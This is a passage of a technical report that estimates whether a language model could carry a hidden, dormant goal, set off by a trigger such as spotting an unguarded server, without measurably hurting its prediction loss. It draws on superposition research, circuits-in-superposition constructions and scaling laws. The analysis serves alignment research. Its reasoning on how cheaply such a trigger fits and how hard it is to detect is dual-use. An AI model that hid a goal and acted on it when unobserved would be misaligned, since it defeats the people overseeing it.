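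A goal can therefore stay hidden only if the model detects its trigger with fairly little noise. Representing the trigger in a direction that overlaps less with common features would reduce the noise, but would leave less capacity for prediction. Requiring two readings with independent noise would also work, and would reduce the higher rate to about one in 100 million. A reliable trigger is harder to fit into a crowded layer than the rest of the dormant mechanism.

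### How much of the check could reuse existing features

The check takes fewer resources if the predictor already represents the signs it depends on. Suppose an opportunity consists of five circumstances, each of which already has a feature because it helps to predict text. One neuron could add up the values of these five features and activate only when the sum exceeds 4.5. It would need new weights but add only one feature, which would almost never be active. Computing such combinations also takes resources, and can take more than storing the results.

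*Representational Capacity* (2026) cites 2024 work that extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model's activations have dimensions. The model had learned these features in its ordinary training, so representing them required nothing extra.

Overlap can also be useful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence, from a fairly small set of features with human ratings, that the overlap between related features reflects their meaning. The floor treats all overlap as harmful, so it may overstate the harm from adding a feature that is close in meaning to existing ones. For a trigger, though, such overlap also causes more false alarms. A feature for "unguarded server" that overlaps with the one for "server" is partly active whenever a text mentions servers.

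The predictor may lack some of what the check needs. It has reason to distinguish a novel about an unguarded server from a real log of one, because the two texts continue differently. It has much less reason to represent whether anyone will act on its next token, because training doesn't reward it for the effects of its outputs. A goal that activates only when an opportunity is real would need such a feature or a substitute. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a realistic check an ordinary predictor already contains.

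### Superposition in trained networks

Researchers don't know the true features of a trained language model, so they estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to describe the model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the result to estimate how many features a layer effectively carries. They calculate each feature's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then the effective number of features:

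*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

If 1,000 features have equal shares, *F* is 1,000. If one feature accounts for half of the activation and the other 999 split the rest equally, *F* is about 63. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

In Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, an early feed-forward block had the most effective features. Bereska and colleagues give the number as 10,000 in one part of their paper (20 per neuron) and 5,600 in another (about 11 per neuron). Small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences never had more than one effective feature per neuron, and their performance collapsed when the researchers compressed them further. The researchers think this is probably because such tasks keep the same features active on almost every input, so the features can't use the same neurons at different times.

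The absolute counts depend on the length of the autoencoder's list, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using them mainly for comparisons. The measure also, by design, gives little weight to rare features. A dormant feature responsible for a billionth of the activation would raise a count of 5,600 by about one part in 100 million, so this method could not reveal a goal that is almost never active.

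Borobia and colleagues measured how close published sets of directions come to the overlap floor. They examined 40 matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the feed-forward blocks of a language model. The matrices had 4.5 to 85 times as many directions as dimensions. With the best full-strength linear readout, the total squared overlap was 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the floor, so the floor is a good estimate of the total for these matrices.

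Random directions come even closer to the floor, at 1.0000 to 1.0005 times its value, so being close to it doesn't show that training found an efficient arrangement. In one model, autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy also stayed within 0.7% of the floor, while those trained on the real model were further from it in all ten layers compared. The excess over the floor therefore seems to come from what that model had learned. Being close to the floor also doesn't show that the features can be told apart. Ten identical copies of a set of perpendicular directions reach the floor exactly, but no readout can separate a feature from its nine duplicates.

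Both studies rely largely on sparse autoencoders, whose directions may not be the ones the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, even though their directions had barely moved from random starting values. There is good evidence that language models represent more features than dimensions, but the number of features per dimension is uncertain.

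Superposition might also make it easier for a trigger to appear by accident. The critic in the LessWrong discussion cited adversarial examples as a precedent. Small overlaps between features let an attacker activate one feature by slightly changing many others. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. But superposition alone does not explain the vulnerability, because Bereska and colleagues found that training image classifiers against attacks reduced the number of effective features in small networks and on hard tasks, but increased it in large networks on easy tasks.

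### Mixed neurons in layers with room to spare

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. This also happens when a network has plenty of space, so engineers cannot use it to tell how full a layer is.

One reason is that feature directions need not line up with neurons. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. The features still don't interfere with each other, and rotating the coordinates separates them completely.

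Lecomte and colleagues identified another cause in 2024 by studying small networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. As Shi and colleagues describe the result, random starting weights can place several features near the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a constant fraction of features collide in this way even when neurons outnumber features.

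Measurements of neurons alone can't separate these causes from a shortage of space. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to each class of text in several datasets. For IMDB, a collection of film reviews with two classes, the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But both classes are film reviews, so many of the shared neurons may simply respond to what the classes have in common.

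Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, can make neurons more mixed while reducing superposition. Earlier work found that it makes neurons respond to more features, because each feature has to be spread over several neurons to remain available when some are switched off. But in small networks trained on a logical task, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half. They suggest that the redundant copies take up space, leaving room for fewer features.

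A layer full of mixed neurons may therefore still have room for an extra function. Even when a layer has free neurons, the function may not use them. If its features happened to start out on neurons that also serve prediction, they could stay there and interfere with prediction.

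## Computing with overlapping features

A hidden goal needs computation as well as storage, because its trigger must combine stored features into new ones. Computing a new feature takes much more capacity than storing one. A layer 10,000 numbers wide can store tens of billions of features, but a network of that width can compute only a few million arbitrary ones. Even so, ten thousand extra features would take up well under 1% of the network's weights. Noise may be a bigger problem than lost capacity, because the weights of a computation pass on errors even while it is inactive.

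### The AND of two stored features

The logical AND of two features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. If each feature has its own neuron, one more neuron can compute their AND:

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

The sum inside is 1 if both features are active and 0 or −1 otherwise, so the neuron is active only when both are.

In superposition, the neuron also picks up interference from the other active features, and later layers inherit the error.

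Computing an AND also requires more information than storing features does. To store features, a layer only needs directions that overlap little, and random directions will do. By a standard bound, 10,000 dimensions have room for at least 70 billion directions, no two of which overlap by more than 0.1, and features can be assigned to these directions in any way. An AND, however, has to connect one particular pair of features. With 100,000 features there are about 5 billion pairs, so specifying one takes about 32 bits, which the weights have to contain.

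### Adler and Shavit's bounds

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) derive limits on network size that differ for storing results and computing them. The main task they study is computing *m*′ ANDs, each of two input features. If only a few features are active at once, storing the *m*′ results can take as few as log *m*′ dimensions, up to a constant factor, but computing them takes on the order of *m*′ log *m*′ parameters and at least √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons.

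The proof works by counting possible behaviours. Suppose a single architecture must be able to output 10,000 ANDs in any order, with only its parameters setting the order. There are 10,000! possible orders, and *B* bits of parameters can distinguish at most 2ᴮ of them, so *B* must be at least log₂(10,000!), or about 118,000 bits. For *m*′ ANDs, the bound log₂(*m*′!) grows like *m*′ log₂ *m*′, which gives about 130,000 bits here.

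The argument still works if the network makes some mistakes. Adler and Shavit consider only a set of orders in which any two differ on more than twice as many inputs as the network may get wrong. As with an error-correcting code, one can still work out the intended order from the network's behaviour. The set is large enough to give a bound of the same order of magnitude.

A network with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has on the order of *n*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, computing *m*′ features requires *n*² to be at least about *m*′ log *m*′, so the network can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. At a width of 10,000, this limit is 10⁸/13.3, or about 7.5 million features, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms.

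By this measure, 10,000 new features take up little capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, the 130,000 bits for these features take up about 65,000 of the 100 million weights in one square layer.

### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any such set of ANDs with about √*m*′ log *m*′ neurons, only slightly more than the minimum. It works in four steps:

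1. The network estimates each input feature by averaging the neurons that carry it.
2. It sends both inputs of an AND to a random set of neurons chosen for that AND. Each neuron adds them, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU.
3. It averages over the set to estimate the AND, then sets small values to zero to remove the remaining noise.
4. It encodes the cleaned results in overlapping form for the next layer.

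The sets of neurons overlap, so a neuron may also respond to the inputs of other ANDs, but averaging reduces these errors. Features that feed many ANDs would disturb too many sets, so the network handles them separately. Each round removes its own noise, so errors do not build up no matter how many rounds there are.

The basic construction allows only two active input features at a time. Allowing *v* of them multiplies its size by about *v* · 2ᵛ · log *m*, where *m* is the number of input features. With 10 active features, *v* · 2ᵛ is already 10,240, and with 100 it is about 10³². The construction is therefore no evidence that a language model with many active features could come close to 7.5 million. The upper limit doesn't depend on this construction.

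### Particular functions can be cheaper

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any member of a large family of functions. Adler and Shavit stress that it sets no minimum for any particular function, which may have a much shorter description than most.

The network in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) computes the AND of every pair of features, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. As Shi and colleagues describe it, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and activates when at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives that pair's AND. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the required width grows as the square root of the number of features, which is about 316 for 100,000 features stored in superposition.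 Adler and Shavit's bound for 5 billion ANDs in arbitrary order would be about 400,000 neurons.

The ignored factors can be enormous, though. Shi and colleagues note that the version of this construction with one input per feature includes a factor of (log *m*)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

Hänni and colleagues also show that suitable random layers already make the AND of every pair of features readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A predictor's layers might also happen to contain the components of a trigger, in which case adding a goal would only require weights that read out the right combination. Something must still supply the information needed to choose that combination, but a handful of such choices takes a few hundred bits.

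### Many small networks inside a large one

Pursuing a goal takes longer computations than a single AND. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post by researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, shows how to pack many small networks, or circuits, into a larger host network. This construction is the closest formal model of a second program running inside a predictor. If there are *T* circuits with *n* parameters each, and at most *k* of them run on any input, the host needs on the order of *kTn* parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Sharing neurons lets the host contain more circuits than its width would otherwise allow, but the circuits can't have more parameters in total than the host.

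The original error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where noise grew too quickly. Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq corrected it in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025). In their construction, a host network with *D* neurons per layer runs circuits with *d* neurons per layer, and *z* circuits are active at a time. The host represents each circuit neuron with several of its own neurons and computes its value by averaging them. Any two neurons from different circuits share at most one host neuron.

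Activity in the running circuits leaks into inactive circuits through these shared neurons. The weights of the inactive circuits then process the leaked signal and return it to the running circuits as noise in the next layer. From the second layer onwards, the typical noise relative to the signal is about

√((*l* − 1) *z* *T* *d*² / *D*²)

where *l* is the layer. *T* counts every circuit, including the inactive ones, because their weights stay in place. For every circuit to work on every input, *T* can be at most about *D*²/(*z*²*d*²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

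This result depends on several conditions:

- The number of active circuits must be far smaller than *D*/*d*.
- All activations of an inactive circuit must be zero, and small amounts of noise must not switch it on.
- The weights of different circuits must be uncorrelated. Linsefors and Bushnaq make this assumption to simplify the construction and think that a more complicated version could do without it.

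The host needs some way to suppress errors, which would otherwise grow by a factor of about √(*Td*/*D*) per layer. This factor is greater than one whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the host.

In a host 10,000 neurons wide with 10,000 circuits of width 10, ten of which run at a time, the formula gives noise of about 0.3 times the signal in the second layer, ignoring constants. Adding 100 dormant circuits raises the variance of this noise by 1% on every input, while adding one circuit that always runs raises it by 10%.

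Unlike a dormant feature, a dormant program therefore adds noise on every input. The model does not estimate how much this noise would increase log loss, which would depend on how much noise the predictor's own circuits tolerate. It also treats the circuits as independent, so it does not cover a goal that reuses the predictor's own planning circuits.

### What happened when researchers built one

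*Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction with weights set by hand. The host had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits of width 4. Each circuit had an "on-indicator", a value of 1 or 0 that determined whether it ran. An active circuit rotated a pair of numbers by a fixed angle at each step.

With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for the first four of five rotations, but all 557 circuits did so only for the first two. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. If constants and logarithmic factors are ignored, the theoretical limit with one active circuit is *D*²/*d*², or 62,500 circuits, so errors became serious at less than 1% of that number.

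The failures started in the on-indicators. Once noise pushed an inactive circuit's indicator above 0.25, the circuit began to switch on, which created more noise and switched on others. In the comments, a member of the team says that the theory works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below 0.004. That allows 250 circuits in this host, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. If the same limit held at a width of 10,000, the host could contain 25,000 circuits of width 4, ten times as many as without sharing. A later construction, *Ping pong computation in superposition*, eliminates the noise, but only when one circuit is active at a time.

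A hidden goal would need a similarly reliable on-indicator. A commenter on the rotation experiment argues that language models already learn simple indicators of this kind, citing research on features that track whether a model recognizes a name and control whether it looks up facts about it. The commenter says that in GPT-2 small this indicator is a single neuron in the first layer, although the lookup it controls is probably very complex. This somewhat supports the LessWrong critic's idea of a one-activation switch, but a name, like the critic's keyword, is much easier to recognize than a real opportunity.

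### The width needed for reliable ANDs

Most of these limits ignore constant factors. Li, Jiang and colleagues calculated the constants for one simple design in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (October 2026). They store *m* features as random directions, activate *k* of them at random, and give every pair its own output unit. Each unit adds its readings of its two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a bias. Without noise the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the bias has to lie between 1 and 2.

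The required width depends on the bias and the standard of reliability. The table gives the formulas for when ln *k* is negligible compared with ln *m*, then the widths from the full formulas for 100 active features out of 100,000.

| Standard | Bias | Width when ln *k* is negligible | Width for 100 active of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors approaches zero | 1.5 | 16 *k* ln *m* | 25,800 |
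| Average number of errors approaches zero | Optimized | 4 *k* ln *m* | 19,900 |
| Probability of any error approaches zero | 1.5 | 8 *k* ln *m* | 24,500 |
| Probability of any error approaches zero | Optimized | 2 *k* ln *m* | 19,300 |

The average number of errors is the stricter standard because many units share the same readings, so one unusually noisy reading can make many of them fail together. Even if this happens rarely, it can keep the average high.

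The simple formulas are misleading at realistic sizes. For 100 active features out of 100,000, 2*k* ln *m* gives a width of only 2,300, while the full formula gives 19,300. A correction that Li and colleagues use for finite sizes lowers this to about 12,600. A layer with 10,000 dimensions would still be too narrow to get all 5 billion ANDs right at once. These widths cover only the layer that stores the features, not the output units.

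A trigger needs only a few ANDs, and it can tolerate misses much better than prediction can. In a 10,000-dimensional layer with 100 active features, a unit with a bias of 1.5 gives a false alarm in about 2 of every 10,000 cases in which only one of its two features is active. Raising the bias to 1.7 reduces this to less than one in two million, but the unit then misses about 2% of the cases in which both are active. Prediction doesn't suffer when the trigger fails to fire, so training would not penalize these misses. A feature that helps prediction would be less useful if the network missed it 2% of the time.

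### What gradient descent finds

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether it can. The dispute began with a 2025 experiment in which Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rarely active features. The network's loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

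In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the experiment had also mixed the features linearly, so part of the task was to reproduce that mixture. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Their curves come from single training runs and they did not fully explain the mechanism, but the lower loss was no longer good evidence of computation in superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the task without mixing. When training minimized the squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. When it minimized higher powers of the error, which penalize large errors more heavily, the network spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features. In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. In every pair of features they tested, activating the other feature's neurons in the same pattern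 changed the output to that feature. This is strong evidence that the network used this shared code. Gradient descent can therefore find such solutions, depending on the loss function. Language models minimize log loss, so it is unclear which result applies to them.

Experiments with ANDs also give mixed results. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks to compute ANDs and found the same kind of routing as in Adler and Shavit's construction, where each AND has its own set of neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found dense circuits in a network trained to compute every pairwise AND. The theoretical constructions, by contrast, generally use weights that are mostly zero.

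Depth may explain some of this disagreement. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's model, the largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards, so a network with a single computing layer gains little by suppressing them. In a preliminary experiment, Linsefors found that such networks did not confine each circuit to a few neurons until she added noise to their inputs to imitate a deeper network.

There is much less evidence about language models. Bushnaq reports very early results from splitting GPT-2 small's weights into independent components. The model rarely had more of the simplest circuit pieces than neurons in a layer. He doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that models may instead share general circuits between tasks. For example, all the lookups that return "Paris" could use the same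 neurons. If Bushnaq is right, these models could in theory hold far more computations than they do, but gradient descent may be unable to use that room for either prediction or a goal.

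## What diverted capacity costs in prediction loss

Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many trained models, can be used to estimate how much worse a network would predict if some of its capacity were diverted. By the best-known law, diverting 1% of a trillion-parameter predictor to another function would raise its log loss by about 0.0001 nats per token, and diverting a million parameters would raise it by about 0.00000001. Both increases are much smaller than the differences between training runs that start from different random numbers, but over ten trillion tokens even the smaller one adds up to about 115,000 nats. These estimates assume that carrying an extra function raises the loss as much as making the network smaller, and a function that is active on every token could raise it much more.

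### From parameters to nats

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited training. The formula is often called the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test their conclusions.

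Suppose a fraction *f* of the parameters serves another function. Prediction keeps (1 − *f*)*N* parameters, so the loss rises by

A/((1 − f)N)^α − A/N^α ≈ α f A/N^α

The published constants are A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. For a trillion parameters, N^α is about 12,000 and A/N^α is about 0.034 nats, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss only about 0.034 nats lower. Diverting 1% of the parameters raises the loss by 0.34 × 0.01 × 0.034, or about 0.000115 nats per token. Diverting a million parameters, a ten-thousandth as many, raises it by about 1.15 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

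| Capacity diverted | Cost in a billion-parameter model | Cost in a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| A million parameters | 0.00012 | 0.0000000115 |
| 1% of the parameters | 0.0012 | 0.000115 |
| Half of the parameters | 0.094 | 0.009 |

The loss added by each diverted parameter is roughly 10,000 times smaller in the larger model. A factor of 1,000 comes from the parameter being a smaller share of that model, and the remaining factor of about 10 comes from the size term, which falls from 0.35 to 0.034 nats.

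Bushnaq suggests measuring small changes in loss in terms of training compute, which makes these increases look less trivial. A model with 1% fewer parameters takes about 1% less compute to train on the same text. If the original model is close to the best size for its compute budget, the smaller one will perform about as well as any model trained with 1% less compute. Diverting 1% of the parameters therefore does about as much harm as losing 1% of the training compute. If a trillion-parameter model cost a billion dollars to train, diverting 1% of its parameters would be equivalent to losing ten million dollars of compute, and diverting a million parameters would be equivalent to losing a thousand dollars.

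The calculation holds the amount of training text fixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) instead holds compute fixed to derive the best model size. At that size, a slightly smaller model predicts equally well, because the compute it saves can be used to train on more text. A hidden function frees no compute for more text, because its parameters use compute whether or not they help with prediction.

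### How well the laws agree

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published plot and refitted the formula. They found that the original optimizer had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants fit worse. The corrections mainly affect *E* and the data term. The new values of A and α, 482 and 0.348, do not differ significantly from the old ones, and they predict almost the same increase in loss from diverting parameters.

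A newer study varies more. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula fitted poorly when a model was very large or very small for its amount of text. A formula that lets size and data interact worked better:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

with *k* about 0.41. The table gives the cost of diverting 1% of a trillion parameters under each law. The interacting formula also needs an amount of text, here ten trillion tokens.

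| Law | A | α | Cost of 1% (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 constants | 406.4 | 0.34 | 0.000115 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 re-fit | 482.0 | 0.348 | 0.000112 |
| OpenEuroLLM, Chinchilla formula | 208.5 | 0.281 | 0.00025 |
| OpenEuroLLM, interacting formula | 23,430 | 0.491 | 0.00018 |
| Code models, Chinchilla formula | 534.4 | 0.485 | 0.000004 |

The last row comes from *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), which fitted models of program text. Its size term shrinks much faster, so diverting parameters in a very large model would raise the loss about one-thirtieth as much for code as for general text. The estimates for general text differ by at most a factor of about two. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses a lower exponent, 0.22, but this makes little difference. If a law with that exponent matched Chinchilla's size term at a billion parameters, it would give 0.00017 nats at a trillion.

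Under the interacting formula, parameters also become more valuable as training continues. Diverting 1% of them would raise the loss by 0.00018 nats with ten trillion training tokens and by 0.00025 nats with 100 trillion. This somewhat supports the idea that heavily trained models have less spare capacity, although the effect is small.

All these figures are long extrapolations. A trillion parameters is about 60 times the largest model behind the Chinchilla law and almost 600 times the largest in the OpenEuroLLM study. Ajroldi and colleagues found that their laws could extrapolate over roughly a factor of ten, but they consider it unclear whether the laws hold much further. Even for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which they left out of the fit, the interacting formula had a typical error of 0.0056 nats. That is about 30 times the increase in loss from diverting 1% of capacity, so the estimates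 depend on the formula having the right slope at sizes where the loss it predicts is uncertain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recommends replacing the two-variable Chinchilla formula with a neural network fitted to the losses.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

Engineers start training from random weights and show the model its text in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and changing the seed changes the final loss slightly.

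*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 nats across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens with different seeds. The standard deviation was almost as large when only the starting weights varied (0.0076) or only the order of the text varied (0.0072). In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the training losses of two runs of a 124-million-parameter model typically differed by 0.011 to 0.016 nats. Ajroldi and colleagues measured a smaller standard deviation, about 0.0027 nats, for a 50-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens.

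Diverting 1% of a trillion parameters would change the loss by only about a twentieth of the smallest of these figures. With a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, an experimenter would need about 4,300 training runs with the extra function and 4,300 without it before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Diverting only a million parameters would require 100 million times as many runs. Even diverting half the model would raise the loss by an estimated 0.009 nats, which is about the size of the seed variation in the 300-million-parameter models.

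Large models may vary less than these small ones. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Direct measurements at the largest sizes are unlikely because repeating such training runs is too expensive (*Signal and Noise*, 2025). Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 models with up to 410 million parameters. Training was generally very consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers, so an unusually high loss would not by itself suggest a hidden function.

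Seed variation makes small effects hard to detect by comparing separate runs, but it doesn't stop gradient descent from responding to them. Within one run, each gradient compares slightly different weights on the same text, which removes most of this variation. Seed variation also shows that training doesn't reliably reach the lowest possible loss. It settles on solutions whose losses differ by thousandths of a nat, and a network whose loss is 0.0001 nats higher because of an extra function could easily be among them.

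### The same cost over a whole training run

An exact Bayesian learner, like the one in the keyword example, would compare settings of the weights by their total loss on the training data. Diverting the million parameters adds 1.15 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token, or about 115,000 nats over ten trillion tokens. If two weight settings were equally probable before training, the learner would end up considering the one without the extra function more probable by a factor of e¹¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, a number with about 50,000 digits. Diverting 1% of the parameters would add about 1.15 billion nats over the same training data.

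This supports the logic of Bengio and colleagues' argument that the extra inference a hidden agenda requires should count against it. Gradient descent need not apply the same penalty, because it follows one path through the weights and never compares complete alternatives by their total likelihood.

The total is less decisive when the Bayesian learner compares groups of weight settings, because the number of settings in each group then also matters. Suppose that using the million parameters for prediction requires fixing about 2 bits in each, the amount of factual knowledge per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored. Only about one in e¹'⁴⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings would then be right. A gain of 115,000 nats would not make up for this, and the learner would put most of its probability on networks that leave these parameters free. A goal that also needed precise settings would incur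 a similar penalty.

The Chinchilla law gives a much smaller increase in loss than the earlier estimate for stored facts. In that example, taking 10 million parameters from facts that each appeared 100 times raised the loss by 0.000035 nats per token. The law gives 0.000000115 nats per token for the same number of parameters, about 300 times less. By the law, each of the last parameters added to a trillion-parameter model reduces the total loss over ten trillion tokens by only about 0.1 nats. A parameter that held 2 bits of useful knowledge would reduce it by 1.4 nats if that knowledge were needed even once. Either gradient descent makes poor use of the last parameters in very large models, or the law underestimates their value when extended this far. Diverting them could therefore raise the loss hundreds of times more than the law predicts, although for a million parameters the increase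 would still be only a few millionths of a nat per token.

### A smaller model and a shared one

The scaling law compares separately trained models of different sizes, each of which can use all its parameters for prediction throughout training. It does not cover functions that compete for capacity inside one network. Using it to estimate how much a hidden function raises prediction loss therefore requires assuming that the remaining parameters predict as well as a separately trained model of that size.

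This is most plausible if the extra function occupies a fixed block of weights from the start, because training can then arrange the other weights around it. If the function takes over weights late in training, the predictor loses some that it was already using, and replacing them takes time. Prediction loss would increase less than the law implies if the extra function reused the predictor's machinery, and more if the two interfered with each other.

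The pruning results can be roughly compared with the Chinchilla law, which predicts that a model with 32 billion parameters would have 0.014 nats higher loss if it lost 30% of them. Deleting that share of OLMo-3-32B's weights raised its loss by 0.01 to 0.03 nats on three tests. For Gemma-3-27B, however, the increase was about 4 nats, hundreds of times more than the law would predict. The test texts also differ from those used to fit the law, so the agreement for OLMo may be a coincidence. At best, the law estimates the increase in loss when training has adapted the rest of the network well.

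It also treats all parameters alike, although a hidden function may need more of one resource than another. The increase in prediction loss then depends on what the function displaces. Researchers have proposed two main explanations of why larger models predict better.

### If the rarest skills go first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each either learned or not. A skill might be a fact or a method such as continuing a numbered list. Training learns the most frequently used skills first. The frequency of the *k*th skill follows a power law:

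p_k ∝ 1/k^(α + 1)

If the network has learned the *n* most common skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from the rarer ones, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to *N*, which gives the size term of the Chinchilla law.

A trillion-parameter model whose skills took a million parameters each would have a million skills. With α = 0.34, the rarest would be useful on about one token in 390 million. Removing it would have to raise the loss by about 4.5 nats on each of those tokens to match the increase predicted by the scaling law. The skill would be useful about 26,000 times in ten trillion tokens, so the total increase would be the same 115,000 nats. Goal machinery that displaced this skill would cause a large increase in loss, but only on those few tokens.

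Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism by training small networks on 500 artificial subtasks, some far more common than others. Each subtask was to tell whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest. Performance on each subtask improved suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The order was less regular when network size varied than when the amount of data varied, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned. A small network might therefore learn a rare subtask but miss a fairly common one.

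The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights in the smallest Pythia model would have to change to predict them better. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while their theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strict test of it. Predictions for most tokens also improved gradually over several model sizes, which the theory can explain only if several skills contribute to predicting each token.

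The prediction of −1.08 came from a scaling exponent of 0.083, measured by treating the mean loss itself as a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that leaving out the irreducible loss *E* dramatically underestimates the exponent. Leaving it out would also overstate how much diverting capacity raises the loss. If a total loss of 1.8 nats fell with an exponent of 0.083, diverting 1% of the parameters would raise it by 0.0015 nats, about 13 times the Chinchilla estimate.

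Other findings give partial support. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds agree sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. We would expect this if every training run learns the common skills but the rare skills learned vary between runs. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skills model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes research in which the order of learning depends on prerequisites as well as frequency. If skills build on one another, a network short of capacity should keep a rarely used skill that many others need.

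An extra function never lowers the loss, so it has no place in this order. The skills model, like the toy model of superposition, can therefore only estimate how much an existing extra function raises the loss.

### If every prediction gets noisier

Alternatively, a smaller network may keep all its features but pack them more tightly. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with up to 10,240 features, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and its loss was the total contribution of the features it left out, much as in the skills model. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features. Their average squared overlap was about 1/*m*, where *m* is the network's width, and the loss fell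 in proportion to 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured how much the tokens' directions overlapped in the output matrix. The overlaps fell roughly as 1/*m*. They fitted the part of the loss that depends on model size as an inverse power of the width and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. For the Chinchilla models, the exponent was 0.88 ± 0.06.

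This agreement does not establish the cause of the loss. As Shi and colleagues point out, the measurements do not identify the mechanism throughout the network. They cover only one matrix at the network's end, and the toy model has no layers that process text. Width and depth also grow together in these model families, so a fit to width alone may include the benefit of extra layers.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the two:

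L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

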